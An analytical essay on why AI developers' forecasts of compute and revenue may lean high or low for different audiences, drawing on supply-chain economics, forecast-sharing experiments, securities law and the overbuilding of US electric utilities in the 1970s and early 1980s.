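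Two statements Amodei made in 2026 about planning for tenfold growth may be consistent because they concern different periods. In February, he said that he couldn't order compute for the end of 2027 on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. In May, VentureBeat quoted him as saying that Anthropic had "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year", but that remark was about the first quarter of 2026. Fear of bankruptcy, if it lowers orders, should lower them much more for a date two years away than for the next few months. Alternatively, he may have been speaking loosely on one of the two occasions.

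### Leaning without unequal costs

Some honest forecasts lean high or low for reasons unrelated to the cost of errors. The simplest reason is that the developer reports the mean of a lopsided distribution. In the running example, a developer that forecasts the mean, 138, will be too high about two times out of three. Anyone who estimated its costs from how often its forecasts were too high or too low would conclude that a shortage cost it nearly twice as much as a surplus, even if the developer had never considered the difference.

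Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in each of three years, and a forecaster with little other evidence might reasonably extrapolate that trend. If growth then slows, the forecast is soon several times too high, as in Amodei's fivefold case. Extrapolating can also produce a forecast that is too low. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that its revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis. Both therefore roughly tripled in three months, when the plan allowed for a 78 percent increase, so demand ended the quarter about two thirds higher than planned. Amodei blamed this for the company's difficulties with compute.

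Uncertainty about the growth rate itself also raises the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks fivefold and twentyfold annual growth are equally likely. After one year, the average of the two outcomes is 12.5 times today's revenue. After two years it is about 212 times, more than double the 100 times that steady tenfold growth would give. The average is higher even though the forecaster isn't being optimistic, because the faster path adds far more to it than the slower path takes away.

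An optimistic planner may imagine a project going well and leave out most of the ways it could be late or unpopular. Unequal costs should lead a developer to forecast high for the compute it needs and low for the revenue it promises investors, while optimism should make both forecasts high. This comparison only separates the two explanations if investors punish missed promises, which they may not do while a company is growing quickly.

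Amodei's range for 2026 was too low, if anything. In December 2025 he reportedly didn't know whether Anthropic would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year. Revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was about $33 billion, and a fourth quarter equal to the third would bring the year to about $50 billion. If he meant the annual rate at the end of the year, the third quarter's rate of $68 billion was already above his range.

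**Selecting optimistic founders.** An industry can produce forecasts that are too high even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose ten people independently estimate future demand for AI. The true figure is 100, and their estimates are correct on average on a log scale, with a log standard deviation of 0.8. The highest of the ten will usually be more than 300. If only that person starts a company, or investors fund only that one, the public will usually hear a forecast more than three times too high, even though the person estimated honestly. Better information reduces the effect. With a log standard deviation of 0.4, the highest estimate would typically be about 180.

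Founders who understood this would lower their estimates after noticing that nobody else was willing to bet as much. The effect is probably smaller among the leading AI developers than in this example, because their founders have seen much of the same evidence and their errors are unlikely to be independent. For the same reason, they are more likely to all be wrong in the same direction.

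## How forecasts change with the audience

A developer that tells its compute team to plan for 196 units and its investors to expect 51 is only allowing for the cost of its own errors. Many forecasts are also meant to get someone else to act. A cloud company that expects a developer to grow will build more for it, and an investor who expects the same will pay more for the developer's shares. The developer therefore has a reason to change its forecast even if it knows exactly what demand will be.

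Suppose a developer gains $1 for each unit it adds to a listener's estimate of demand, and that overstating demand by x units eventually costs it 0.025x² dollars in lost trust. Each further unit of exaggeration costs about 0.05x dollars, which reaches the $1 gain at 20 units, so a developer that expects demand of 100 will forecast 120. A listener who knows the gain and the cost can subtract 20 and recover the developer's real expectation. The developer would still lose by not exaggerating, because this listener would take an honest 100 to mean 80. A listener who wrongly thinks the developer gains $2 a unit will subtract 40 and end up 20 units too low.

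### Asking for more than you want

If a developer gives a supplier too high a forecast but hasn't signed a contract, the error costs the developer little, because the supplier owns the idle machines. If the forecast is too low, the developer runs short of computing power. Its forecasts to suppliers are therefore likely to be too high, especially when capacity is scarce.

Suppose two developers each want 141 units, and a supplier with only 200 units divides them in proportion to orders. If both ask for what they want, each gets 100. If one asks for 282 and the other for 141, the first gets 133 and the second gets 67. If both ask for 282, each gets 100 again, and the supplier's orders total twice the real demand.

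Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed a version of this in which exaggerating is risky. Buyers order before anyone knows how much the supplier can make and must take whatever they are allocated, so a buyer that orders too much has to take the excess if supply is ample. Lee and colleagues proved that buyers still order at least the newsvendor quantity, and normally more. In the running example, if the supplier is equally likely to have 200 units or plenty, the two developers order about 159 units each instead of 141. If the chance of a shortage is 80 percent, they each order about 211. If they could cancel unwanted units for free, they would have no reason to stop at 211.

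Buyers exaggerate only when they expect a shortage, so orders rise and fall more than demand does. The distortion can also build up along a supply chain. A developer's order may pass through a cloud company and a chip designer before it reaches the factory that makes the chips. If the developer, the cloud company and the chip designer each add 13 percent, as the developers do in the equal-odds case, an order for 141 units reaches the factory as an order for about 202. Something similar happens when data centre companies file duplicate requests for grid connections.

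Suppliers have ways to discourage exaggerated orders. General Motors allocated scarce cars to dealers according to past sales, which a dealer couldn't change by ordering more. The same rule would be hard on an AI developer growing tenfold a year, since last year's use is a tenth of what it needs now. Lee and colleagues also describe a contract used by computer companies. The buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery and may change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later. Four weeks after that, it may change the new figure by up to 15 percent, and the result is binding. A buyer that first forecasts 100 units can therefore reduce its order only to 59.5, and has to pay for that many even if it needs fewer.

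### Paying to be believed

Lariviere and Cachon (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, studied a manufacturer that knows more about demand than the only supplier of a critical part. The manufacturer wants the supplier to build as much as possible, and the supplier knows this, so it may ignore even an honest forecast. Lariviere and Cachon looked for contracts that make the forecast believable.

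Suppose two developers each tell a cloud company that they need 200 units of computing power. The large developer's demand is equally likely to be 150 or 250 units, and the small developer's is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The cloud company can't tell which developer is which. It would build 200 units for a developer it knew to be large and 100 for one it knew to be small. Each developer makes $2 of profit on every unit its customers use and, for now, pays nothing for idle units.

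An honest small developer gets 100 units, uses 75 on average and makes $150. If it exaggerates and the cloud company believes the forecast, the developer gets 200 units, uses 100 on average and makes $200. It will therefore exaggerate, and the cloud company has no reason to believe either developer.

If the cloud company asks for a non-refundable deposit of just over $50 from any developer that claims to be large, the small developer tells the truth, because exaggerating would gain it only $50. The large developer would use 100 units if the cloud company thought it was small and 175 on average if the company believed it was large. The extra units would add $150 to its profit, so it pays the deposit. The deposit prevents exaggeration, but it costs the large developer just over $50 even though that developer is honest.

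A take-or-pay contract achieves the same result more cheaply. If a developer that claims to be large has to pay $1 for each of 160 units whether or not it uses them, the small developer would pay an average of $60 for idle units, which is more than it gains by exaggerating. The large developer would have 10 idle units half the time, so it would pay an average of $5 for them. The commitment is expensive only for a customer that doesn't expect to need the capacity, so a supplier can learn something from a customer's willingness to sign.

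The supplier learns from a contract what the developer believes, but an overconfident developer will sign as readily as a well-informed one. The contract is also weaker evidence when the developer has little cash, because the developer would go bankrupt before paying for most of the idle units. If another company guarantees the payments, as Broadcom does for some of Anthropic's, the contract reflects the guarantor's confidence as much as the developer's.

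Suppliers can also have an incentive to cheat, by taking the reservation fee and building less capacity than they promised. A customer often can't check how much a supplier has built, and if demand turns out to be low, the customer will never find out. Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts limit this risk because Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver.

A supplier can usually trust a low forecast, because a customer with high demand would hurt itself by giving one. AI may be an exception, because Google and Amazon compete with the developers they supply. A developer might understate its growth to avoid alerting a competitor or to get a better price.

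### How chip equipment makers treated an unreliable customer

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) uses the records of one of the world's largest chip makers and its 78 suppliers of production equipment. The tools cost $1.4 million each on average, and each had only one supplier. The chip maker sent provisional orders sometimes two years or more ahead, but usually made a firm commitment only three to six months before delivery. A supplier that waited for the firm commitment to start work could not deliver on time, so suppliers had to decide how far to trust the provisional orders.

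Between September 1999 and July 2001, the chip maker turned only 53.2 percent of 3,031 provisional orders into firm ones. Suppliers responded by delivering tools later, by about a quarter of a month for every month the chip maker had moved an order's delivery date.

Cancellations also caused delays, especially when the industry was busy. Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that when the chip maker's recent cancellation rate with a supplier was ten percentage points higher, the supplier delivered its outstanding orders at a rate about 5 percent lower in a slack market and about 25 percent lower in a busy one. A supplier with plenty of other customers loses more by holding capacity for an order that never comes. An AI developer with a poor record would therefore be punished most during a shortage, when it has the strongest incentive to exaggerate its needs.

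The chip maker retaliated by cancelling more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues put the effect at 19 percentage points for one week of lateness, but they seem to have misread their own estimate. In the model they used, a coefficient of 0.19 means roughly five percentage points for each month of lateness.

Cancelling an order doesn't prove that the buyer exaggerated. The data extend into the technology slump of 2001, when an honest chip maker would also have cancelled many orders. But suppliers could not see why an order was cancelled, and they also penalised the chip maker for changing delivery dates, which an honest customer does whenever it learns something new.

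Suppliers may also have been cautious with every customer. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from when suppliers started work that the suppliers treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding stock as about three times as costly as a delay. A supplier with those costs will start late even for a customer it trusts. The chip maker eventually redesigned its system to give suppliers forecasts as ranges, which, unlike single numbers, show how uncertain a forecast is.

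Companies in long relationships can forecast more honestly, because each side can punish the other later. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, found that this works best when the industry is stable, the companies value the relationship, and exaggeration is easy to detect. AI developers and their suppliers deal with each other repeatedly and need each other, but their industry is unstable, and exaggeration is hard to detect when demand can triple in a quarter.

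### Trust between strangers

In 2011, Özalp Özer, Yanchong Zheng and Kay-Yut Chen published a laboratory test of forecasts that cost nothing to make. In *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023) chose to repeat the version in which the original effect was smallest, with 44 participants at the University of Michigan and 46 at Cornell.

In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired a "manufacturer" with a "supplier", anonymously and at random. The manufacturer saw a demand forecast between 100 and 400, and actual demand would fall within 75 units of it. The manufacturer then sent the supplier a report, which could be false. The supplier paid 60 experimental dollars for each unit of capacity and received 75 for each unit the manufacturer bought. The manufacturer earned 25 on each unit it bought and paid nothing for idle capacity, so it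 always wanted the supplier to build more.

When a manufacturer's true forecast was one unit higher, its report was higher by 0.72 units on average at Cornell and 0.75 at Michigan. When the report was one unit higher, suppliers built 0.61 more units at Cornell and 0.59 more at Michigan. In the original experiment, with eight participants and 100 rounds, the corresponding increases were 0.65 units in the report and 0.63 in what suppliers built. These results contradict standard theory, which predicts that the reports will be uninformative. If suppliers believed them, every manufacturer would report 400, so suppliers should ignore the reports and it shouldn't matter what manufacturers say.

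Leider and colleagues' results also show who benefits from exaggeration. A supplier earns 15 on each unit it sells and loses 60 on each idle one, so its critical ratio is 15/(15 + 60), or 0.2. A supplier that knew the true forecast should build 45 units fewer than that forecast.

| True forecast | Average report | Capacity suppliers built | Best capacity if the supplier knew the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
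| 100 | 164–180 | 146–156 | 55 |
| 250 | 276–287 | 212–222 | 205 |
| 400 | 388–395 | 278–287 | 355 |

(The middle columns come from the fitted lines for Michigan and Cornell.)

Manufacturers with weak demand got almost three times as much capacity as they would have from a supplier that knew their demand, while those with strong demand got about a fifth less. Customers with strong demand get less capacity because others exaggerate, which gives them a reason to sign a binding contract. Suppliers' distrust of forecasts may not be the only cause, though, since people in newsvendor experiments order too close to average demand even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

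### Investors and the law on prospectuses

A company that misses a forecast it gave investors loses credibility, and its share price may fall. If its forecast is too low, it sells its shares too cheaply. Which error is worse depends on when investors will find out. They learn of a missed quarterly projection within months, often before the company has finished raising money, so short-range forecasts should tend to be low. Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 until long after the shares are sold, so long-range forecasts should tend to be high. A company that expects to raise money every year has less to gain from a high long-range forecast, because the same investors will question it again.

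In the United States, promising too much can also lead to lawsuits from investors, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements such as revenue projections. Investors who sue over a projection that proved wrong generally lose if the company labelled it as a projection and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the company knew it was false.

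Congress left initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, out of the safe harbour. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue over a materially misleading statement in the registration document, which includes the prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. They can recover only losses, so a buyer whose shares have risen has nothing to claim, however much the company understated its prospects.

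In the running example, the figure to give investors would fall from 51 units to 36 if the legal risk made promising one unit too many nine times as costly as promising one too few, rather than four times. Most companies leave numerical projections out of the prospectus and include many pages of risk factors. The warnings also help to defend the companies, because courts have held that sufficiently specific warnings can make an optimistic statement harmless.

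A prospectus that dwells on risks, as Anthropic's does, is weak evidence that the company is worried, because one that privately expected to succeed would list much the same risks. The company's contracts are more informative, because the law requires it to disclose the important ones whether or not they help sell shares. Once a company is listed, the safe harbour covers its projections, so investors may learn more about its expectations from its first public guidance than from the prospectus.

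### Rivals, staff and governments

A developer has reason to overstate its planned capacity to rivals, because a rival that underestimates it may expand to fill the gap. It also has reason to understate demand, because a rival that overestimates the market will build more. Overstating its plans hurts the developer if a rival tries to match them, and, as Dixit's objection to Spence implies, announced plans won't deter rivals unless the developer has already committed the money. In practice, AI executives describe both their own plans and the market as enormous, so they are probably speaking mainly to investors and suppliers.

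If a developer gives its staff too low a forecast, researchers may leave for a company that seems to have more compute and better prospects. Too high a forecast leads it to hire people it can't afford and damages morale when the growth doesn't come. Forecasts for recruiting should lean high, but only moderately, since employees see the company's results every week. The team that orders compute needs the figure at the critical ratio, without any increase to encourage staff. Staff also adjust the forecasts they give the company. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on beating a target has good reason to predict low sales.

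Governments grant permits, approve power lines and sometimes offer subsidies. If a developer overstates how much electricity AI will need, taxpayers or other electricity customers may bear most of the cost of the surplus, but if it understates the need, its own data centres have to wait for power. Developers' forecasts to governments are therefore likely to be biased upward, unless the government makes them pay for what they request.

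The public figures are large. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to aim for 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and that July it estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. In October 2025, OpenAI urged the government to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, about twice what the country had added in 2024. These are national figures, so they aren't directly comparable with what either company expected to use. They fit the prediction, but also a sincere belief that AI will need that much power.

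Speeches and blog posts reach all these audiences at once. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make a speaker more honest, because a lie that pleases one listener may hurt the speaker with the other. A developer that tells its cloud supplier 196 and its investors 51 risks them comparing the figures. In public it needs one number, or a phrase such as "up to 5 gigawatts", which suppliers can interpret as a plan and investors as an upper limit.

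### Three figures from OpenAI

OpenAI has given very different figures to its staff, the public and its investors. Altman reportedly told staff in September 2025 that the company's long-term goal was 250 gigawatts by 2033. The next month he said publicly that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts, costing about $1.4 trillion, and in November he said that sum covered eight years. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* relays a CNBC report of 20 February 2026 that OpenAI told investors its compute costs could approach $600 billion by the end of the decade.

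The order is roughly what we would expect from the costs of buying too much or too little. Staff heard the largest number, which would come to nearly $12 trillion at the public price per gigawatt, and investors heard the smallest. But the public and investor figures cover different periods. If spending starts small and rises by the same amount each year for eight years, the first five years account for 15/36 of the total, or about $583 billion, so OpenAI could have given investors and the public the same plan. The staff figure was a goal, which can honestly differ from a forecast.

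Anthropic's figures fit the prediction about timing. It slightly beat its reported revenue projection for the second quarter of 2026, while Amodei was predicting trillions of dollars of AI revenue before 2030. But this is only one quarter, in a year when demand surprised almost everyone, including Anthropic, so the low projection may have been an ordinary mistake. A good test would need two forecasts of the same quantity for the same date, given to different audiences at about the same time, and companies rarely let outsiders see both.

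### Plans that shrink later

An announcement can also be a sincere plan that the developer later has to cut back. Suppose a project needs power, financing and construction, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time. There is only about a 51 percent chance that all three will be (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and delays never make a project larger than planned. Announced capacity will therefore exceed delivered capacity on average, even if every developer announces exactly what it intends to build. An executive may truthfully announce a plan for 10 gigawatts while privately expecting 6.

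Some plans depend on people believing them. A lender is more willing to finance a data centre if it thinks the developer will be large enough to pay the rent. A developer might expect to build 10 gigawatts if lenders believe its announcement and 4 if they don't. Announcing 10 gigawatts is then both a forecast and an attempt to make the forecast come true, and the developer may not be able to separate the two.

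The timing of cuts can help distinguish sincere plans from inflated orders. Buyers who exaggerated to get a larger share of scarce capacity will withdraw their extra orders when the shortage ends, even if their own demand hasn't changed. A developer with a sincere plan is more likely to cut it when lenders pull out or a building runs late, which can happen while it is still turning customers away. The timing is worth checking for OpenAI, since some of its announced projects have shrunk.

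## What electric utilities forecast and built, 1970 to 1984

American electric utilities spent much of the 1970s cutting plans they had confidently made a few years earlier. Regulators, auditors and courts later examined the forecasts, contracts and losses, so outsiders know much more about these mistakes than about any AI developer's orders for computing power.

### A similar order with a different payer

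A utility has to commit to a power plant long before it knows how much electricity its customers will want. In 1978 a gas turbine took about two years from the first studies to operation, and a nuclear plant took 12 years or more. A half-built reactor has almost no other use. A utility that runs short has to burn expensive fuel in old plants, buy power from its neighbours or cut off some of its customers.

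Unlike an AI developer, a utility of that time usually had no competitors in its territory, so customers it couldn't serve had no rival to go to. A state commission set its prices and normally let it charge customers for the cost of every "used and useful" plant, plus a return for investors. Customers therefore paid for most of an ordinary surplus. Given the same forecast, the lack of competition should have made utilities order less capacity than AI developers would, while being able to charge customers for surplus plants should have made them order more.

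Utilities measure spare capacity by the reserve margin, which is capacity above peak demand as a percentage of that peak. *Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* (Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill, 1984) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 percent, which planners thought would limit shortages to about one in ten years. Because the last kilowatt of that reserve is needed only about once in ten years, a planner who thinks it worth having must believe that being one kilowatt short on that occasion costs at least as much as keeping a spare kilowatt for ten years. Some analysts thought the standard was too high and suspected that many customers would accept more blackouts in return for lower bills.

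A surplus also does less lasting harm to a utility than to an AI developer, because a power plant runs for 30 or 40 years. If demand grows by 2.6 percent a year and a utility finishes no new plants, its margin falls from 33 percent to 20 percent in about four years. Spare AI chips would lose much of their value in that time.

### The over and under capacity model

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities founded in 1972 for joint research, developed a new way to choose the reserve margin. EPRI Journal's *Planning for Uncertainty* (1978) opens with Rene Males, an EPRI director, recalling how easy forecasting had been when he was in charge of it at the utility Commonwealth Edison. The company's chairman thought growth was so regular that a ten-year forecast could be wrong by a year at most, and that a forecaster might as well "take a ruler and draw a line".

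By 1978 the earlier way of forecasting no longer worked, and planners usually drew up high, medium and low forecasts and settled on a compromise. A 1976 study for California's energy commission had found that this could be expensive. The rate of building that cost consumers least was significantly higher when its analysts allowed for uncertainty about demand than when they treated demand as known. EPRI then brought in consultants who had helped develop the study's method, and they built a better version with planners from Long Island Lighting, Pacific Gas and Electric, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Wisconsin Electric Power.

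The model starts with four kinds of cost. Fixed costs are the yearly charges on money invested in plants. Variable costs cover fuel, maintenance and power bought from neighbouring utilities. Outage costs are what customers lose when the power fails, such as spoiled food, lost business or the price of an emergency generator, and they never appear on an electricity bill. EPRI held the fourth kind, environmental costs, constant, reasoning that an old, heavily used system pollutes more while an oversized one takes up more land.

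The planner then draws a tree of possible demand. In each period demand can grow fast, moderately or slowly, and the planner gives each branch a probability. If fast growth has a 25 percent chance every year, two fast years in a row have about a 6 percent chance. The branches spread apart over time, so the tree shows a wider range of demand for year ten than for year two.

Next the planner picks a reserve margin, and the computer follows every path through the tree, adding plants to keep to that margin. It has to start slow-to-build plants years ahead, before later demand is known. If demand then falls off, it delays plants already under way, which planners call "slipping" them. If demand jumps, it fills the gap with gas turbines, which are quick to build but burn expensive fuel.

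Each path produces a series of yearly costs. The computer converts them to 1978 dollars, spreads them evenly over the planning period, and averages the results across paths, weighted by probability. The result is the expected cost to consumers of planning for that reserve margin. Repeating the calculation for other margins gives a curve of expected cost against reserve margin.

The curve of consumers' costs against the reserve margin is U-shaped. At low margins consumers pay for blackouts and expensive fuel, and at high margins they pay for idle plants. The curve is steeper on the low side, so planning ten points below the best margin costs consumers more than planning ten points above it. In the newsvendor rule, this means the critical ratio is above one half.

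EPRI illustrated the method with two hypothetical utilities. Utility A did best with a margin of 24 percent. It burned a lot of oil, so new coal or nuclear plants would pay for themselves partly by saving fuel, and its hydroelectric dams kept the cost of outages small. Utility B did best at nearly 40 percent. Its existing plants were cheap to run, so new ones saved little fuel, but the existing plants were so large that one failure could leave many customers without power. In general, EPRI advised that a larger margin may cost consumers less overall when demand is harder to forecast.

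One reason to be wary of that advice was that EPRI belonged to the utilities, whose investors earned a return on every plant that regulators accepted, although the model counted only costs to consumers. Another was that the cost of outages was very hard to measure. In the article's hypothetical example, doubling it might raise a utility's best margin by ten points. Jerry Karaganis, who directed the work, said it offered a framework for argument, not final answers.

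A more serious weakness was that the tree contained only the futures its planner could imagine. A utility whose slowest branch assumed 4 percent growth would carefully calculate a margin that offered little protection if demand grew by 2 percent. In 1978 the industry was forecasting 5.2 percent growth.

### The NERC fan

Electricity use grew 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, enough to double in ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew 2.6 percent a year, enough to add only 29 percent in ten years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). Kaufman and colleagues found slower growth over the same years, 2.1 percent for sales and 1.9 percent for peak demand. The office, which advised the US Congress on technology, said the slowdown surprised utilities partly because most of them had forecast demand in the early 1970s by extending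 a trend line, without considering economic growth or prices.

After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity prices rose by 24 percent in 1974 and sales fell for the first time since the Second World War. Prices kept rising for the rest of the decade because of the costs of fuel, pollution controls, borrowing and plant construction.

Each year the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability coordinator, added up its members' forecasts of electricity demand for the next ten years. From 1974 on, each new forecast was lower than the last. Plotted on one chart, the forecasts spread out like a fan, and the industry came to call the chart the NERC fan. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, from the US government's renewable energy laboratory (NREL), gives the forecast growth rate as 5.7 percent a year in 1977, 4.0 percent in 1980 and 2.5 percent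 in 1984.

In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) asked whether forecasters should have seen the slowdown sooner. They compared NERC's forecasts with what simple, well-established models would have produced. This is a fair test, because if simple models would have done just as badly, the errors were due to the decade's events rather than poor forecasting. They describe their answers as partial, and Robert Uhler had a stake in the question, since he had headed EPRI's energy analysis department when it published the 1978 model.

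Two simple rules give a rough idea of the result. One projects that peak demand will grow at the same rate as over the previous ten years. The other uses only the growth since 1973, on the assumption that conditions changed that year. The table compares both with NERC's forecasts, using Kaufman and colleagues' figures for national peak demand up to the year before each forecast.

| Year of forecast | NERC's forecast of yearly growth | Growth over the previous ten years | Growth since 1973 |
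|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

In 1977 the industry forecast that peak demand would grow at close to the old trend rate, more than twice the rate since 1973. The forecast then fell about as fast as the ten-year average did as the boom years dropped out of it. Peak demand grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1976 and 1982, a period that ended in a recession, so projecting the growth rate since 1973 would have been far more accurate.

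But in 1977 that rule would have rested on data from three years that included an oil embargo and a deep recession, so a reasonable forecaster could have expected growth to recover. That expectation was harder to defend by 1979, when the forecast was still more than a percentage point above growth over the previous five years.

An earlier study for EPRI, *NERC summary load forecasts*, examined the forecasts from 1974 to 1983 and offered three possible causes. The economy grew more slowly than expected. Forecasters may also have thought that high electricity prices would be temporary, or they may have underestimated how much customers would cut back when prices rose. The last two are hard to tell apart in the data, but forecasters are more to blame for the second. They could have studied how customers respond to prices, and some didn't try, whereas few people in 1974 could have known how long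 prices would stay high.

*Electricity Planning* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, found that most states approved utilities' investments after only a light check of the forecasts behind them, although states that looked closely had found faults and reached quite different estimates. At the time, utilities were planning for 4.3 percent growth in peak demand, which meant new plants costing about $333 billion by 1989. GAO's *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* (1983) found that many small utilities still forecast by extending past trends, while larger ones had moved to more complex methods.

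### Plants planned, built and abandoned

After lowering their forecasts, utilities also cut their building plans, at great expense. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the utilities' 1972 plans, the most ambitious they ever made, overestimated construction by 25 percent in the late 1970s and by 60 percent in the early 1980s. Even the 1977 plans projected about 75 gigawatts more capacity for the summer of 1982 than the 580 gigawatts that existed then.

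Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, more than twice the number of coal units they cancelled. They gave up about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they had ordered. They had spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on 26 abandoned sites that each cost at least $50 million. The office expected utilities to cancel another 11 units, on which they had already spent $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

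Slow demand was only part of the reason utilities cancelled reactors. After allowing for inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between those finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. A utility might therefore have cancelled a reactor and built a coal plant instead, even if its demand forecast had been right.

Despite the cancellations, generating capacity grew by almost 50 percent from 1973 to 1982. The average reserve margin rose from about 21 percent to about 33 percent, after peaking at about 37 percent when utilities finished plants they had started before the slowdown. Kaufman and colleagues put the 1982 margin at 39 percent, or 57 percent including plants that couldn't run at the summer peak. Joel Darmstadter of the research institute Resources for the Future pointed out that a 1970 government forecast was nearly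 right about capacity but wrong about the demand it was meant to serve. The forecast expected capacity to grow by 6.7 percent a year over the decade, and it grew by 6.0 percent.

State commissions had a good deal of freedom to decide who paid for the surplus. Kaufman and colleagues tested the options on a typical utility. If the commission didn't let the utility charge customers for a new plant at all, the utility defaulted on its debts. If the commission let it charge for the whole plant, some customers responded by using less electricity, which made the surplus bigger. Between these extremes, a commission could let the utility charge for half the plant, or recover its interest payments but no profit for shareholders.

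Investors in general did share the loss. Darmstadter reports that regulators allowed shareholders an average return of 14.2 percent in 1980, but that shareholders earned 11 percent. By 1981 the average utility's shares sold for about 70 percent of the book value of its assets. Almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the top two credit ratings in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s. Utilities had to borrow or sell shares to raise more than two thirds of the money they put into new plants, so lower share prices and credit ratings made the plants harder to finish.

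### Washington's five reactors

The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of small public utilities in the north-west, set out to build five nuclear plants. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, backed the first three. It couldn't back the fourth and fifth, so 88 local utilities signed take-or-pay contracts in July 1976, promising to pay for those two plants even if they were never finished.

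The forecasts behind these contracts had little independent checking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) describes how a regional committee added up its members' forecasts and checked only the arithmetic. If a factory was considering sites in several districts, each utility could count its demand. Bonneville prepared the figures for many of the small utilities, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, notes that the committee then reported the total back to Bonneville. Agreement between the committee and Bonneville was therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

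In 1974 the committee forecast average use of 18,257 megawatts for 1980–81. It lowered the forecast every year, to 16,293 megawatts in 1980. Actual use was 14,830 megawatts. The first forecast was 23 percent too high, and the last, made months before the period began, was still 10 percent too high. Fear of shortages could justify much of the first error but little of the last, because hardly any uncertainty was left by then.

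The committee's supply assumptions also raised the forecast need for new plants, because it calculated the region's expected shortfall as if its rivers would be as low as in the worst drought in 40 years. In an average year the dams could supply another 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts, according to SEC staff, and the fourth and fifth plants together would have produced about 1,700. Preparing for drought is sensible in a region that depends on dams, but the planners added this caution to a demand forecast that was already high, and the official documents for bond buyers did not show how large the effect was.

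The threat of a shortage also pushed utilities to sign the contracts. In June 1976, weeks before they signed, Bonneville formally warned its customers that it might be unable to meet the growth in their demand by the mid-1980s. Some utilities also feared losing customers to private power companies, so even they were in something like a race.

An environmental group sued Seattle, then dropped the suit in return for an independent study of future electricity demand. The study predicted that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive, and that conservation could meet much of the city's need. The city council voted against joining the two plants in the same month that the 88 other utilities signed. Seattle's decision shows that a better forecast was possible with what people knew in 1976.

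The Supply System also gave out different cost forecasts for different purposes. Its managers published "tight but attainable" budgets because they feared a larger budget would encourage contractors to spend it. Their own analysis gave the 1981 budget for all five plants a 20 percent chance of being enough. Bonneville, which had to set electricity prices, used figures that had a 50 percent chance of being enough and were $1.5 billion higher. Each figure suited its user, but the July 1980 bond documents for the fourth and fifth plants didn't mention the 20 percent estimate.

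In November 1980, staff estimated that the five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted. The managing director rejected the estimate and announced an increase of $1.38 billion. The next full budget, in May 1981, raised the total by $7.8 billion. Deliberately low budgeting explains less than a fifth of that increase, and the managers had badly misjudged the rest. The SEC took no enforcement action, partly because it was hard to assign responsibility.

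By then the agency had sold $2.25 billion of bonds for the fourth and fifth plants, as much as it had once expected both to cost. One was 16 percent complete and the other 11 percent, and their estimated cost had risen to almost $12 billion. The agency stopped work on both that month and abandoned them in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had never had the legal power to sign the contracts, and the agency defaulted on all $2.25 billion, then the largest municipal bond default in U.S. history.

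Bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Many were individuals who had bought shares in trusts that held the bonds for their high interest.

People who lent money for the first three plants did much better, although the agency finished only one of them. Bonneville kept paying the lenders and recovered the money from its customers. Its rates had been very low, but they rose in four steps between 1979 and 1983 to more than six times their earlier level, and its customers will be paying off the debt until 2044. Both groups of bonds paid for plants by the same builder, planned on much the same forecasts, and the strength of the guarantee determined whether lenders or electricity users took the loss.

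### Long Island Lighting

Long Island Lighting, one of the four utilities that helped EPRI build its model, had announced a nuclear plant in 1965, at an estimated cost of $65 million to $75 million. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) describes how the company made the plant bigger, federal safety rules tightened, and the local county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Shoreham cost $5.6 billion and never sold any electricity.

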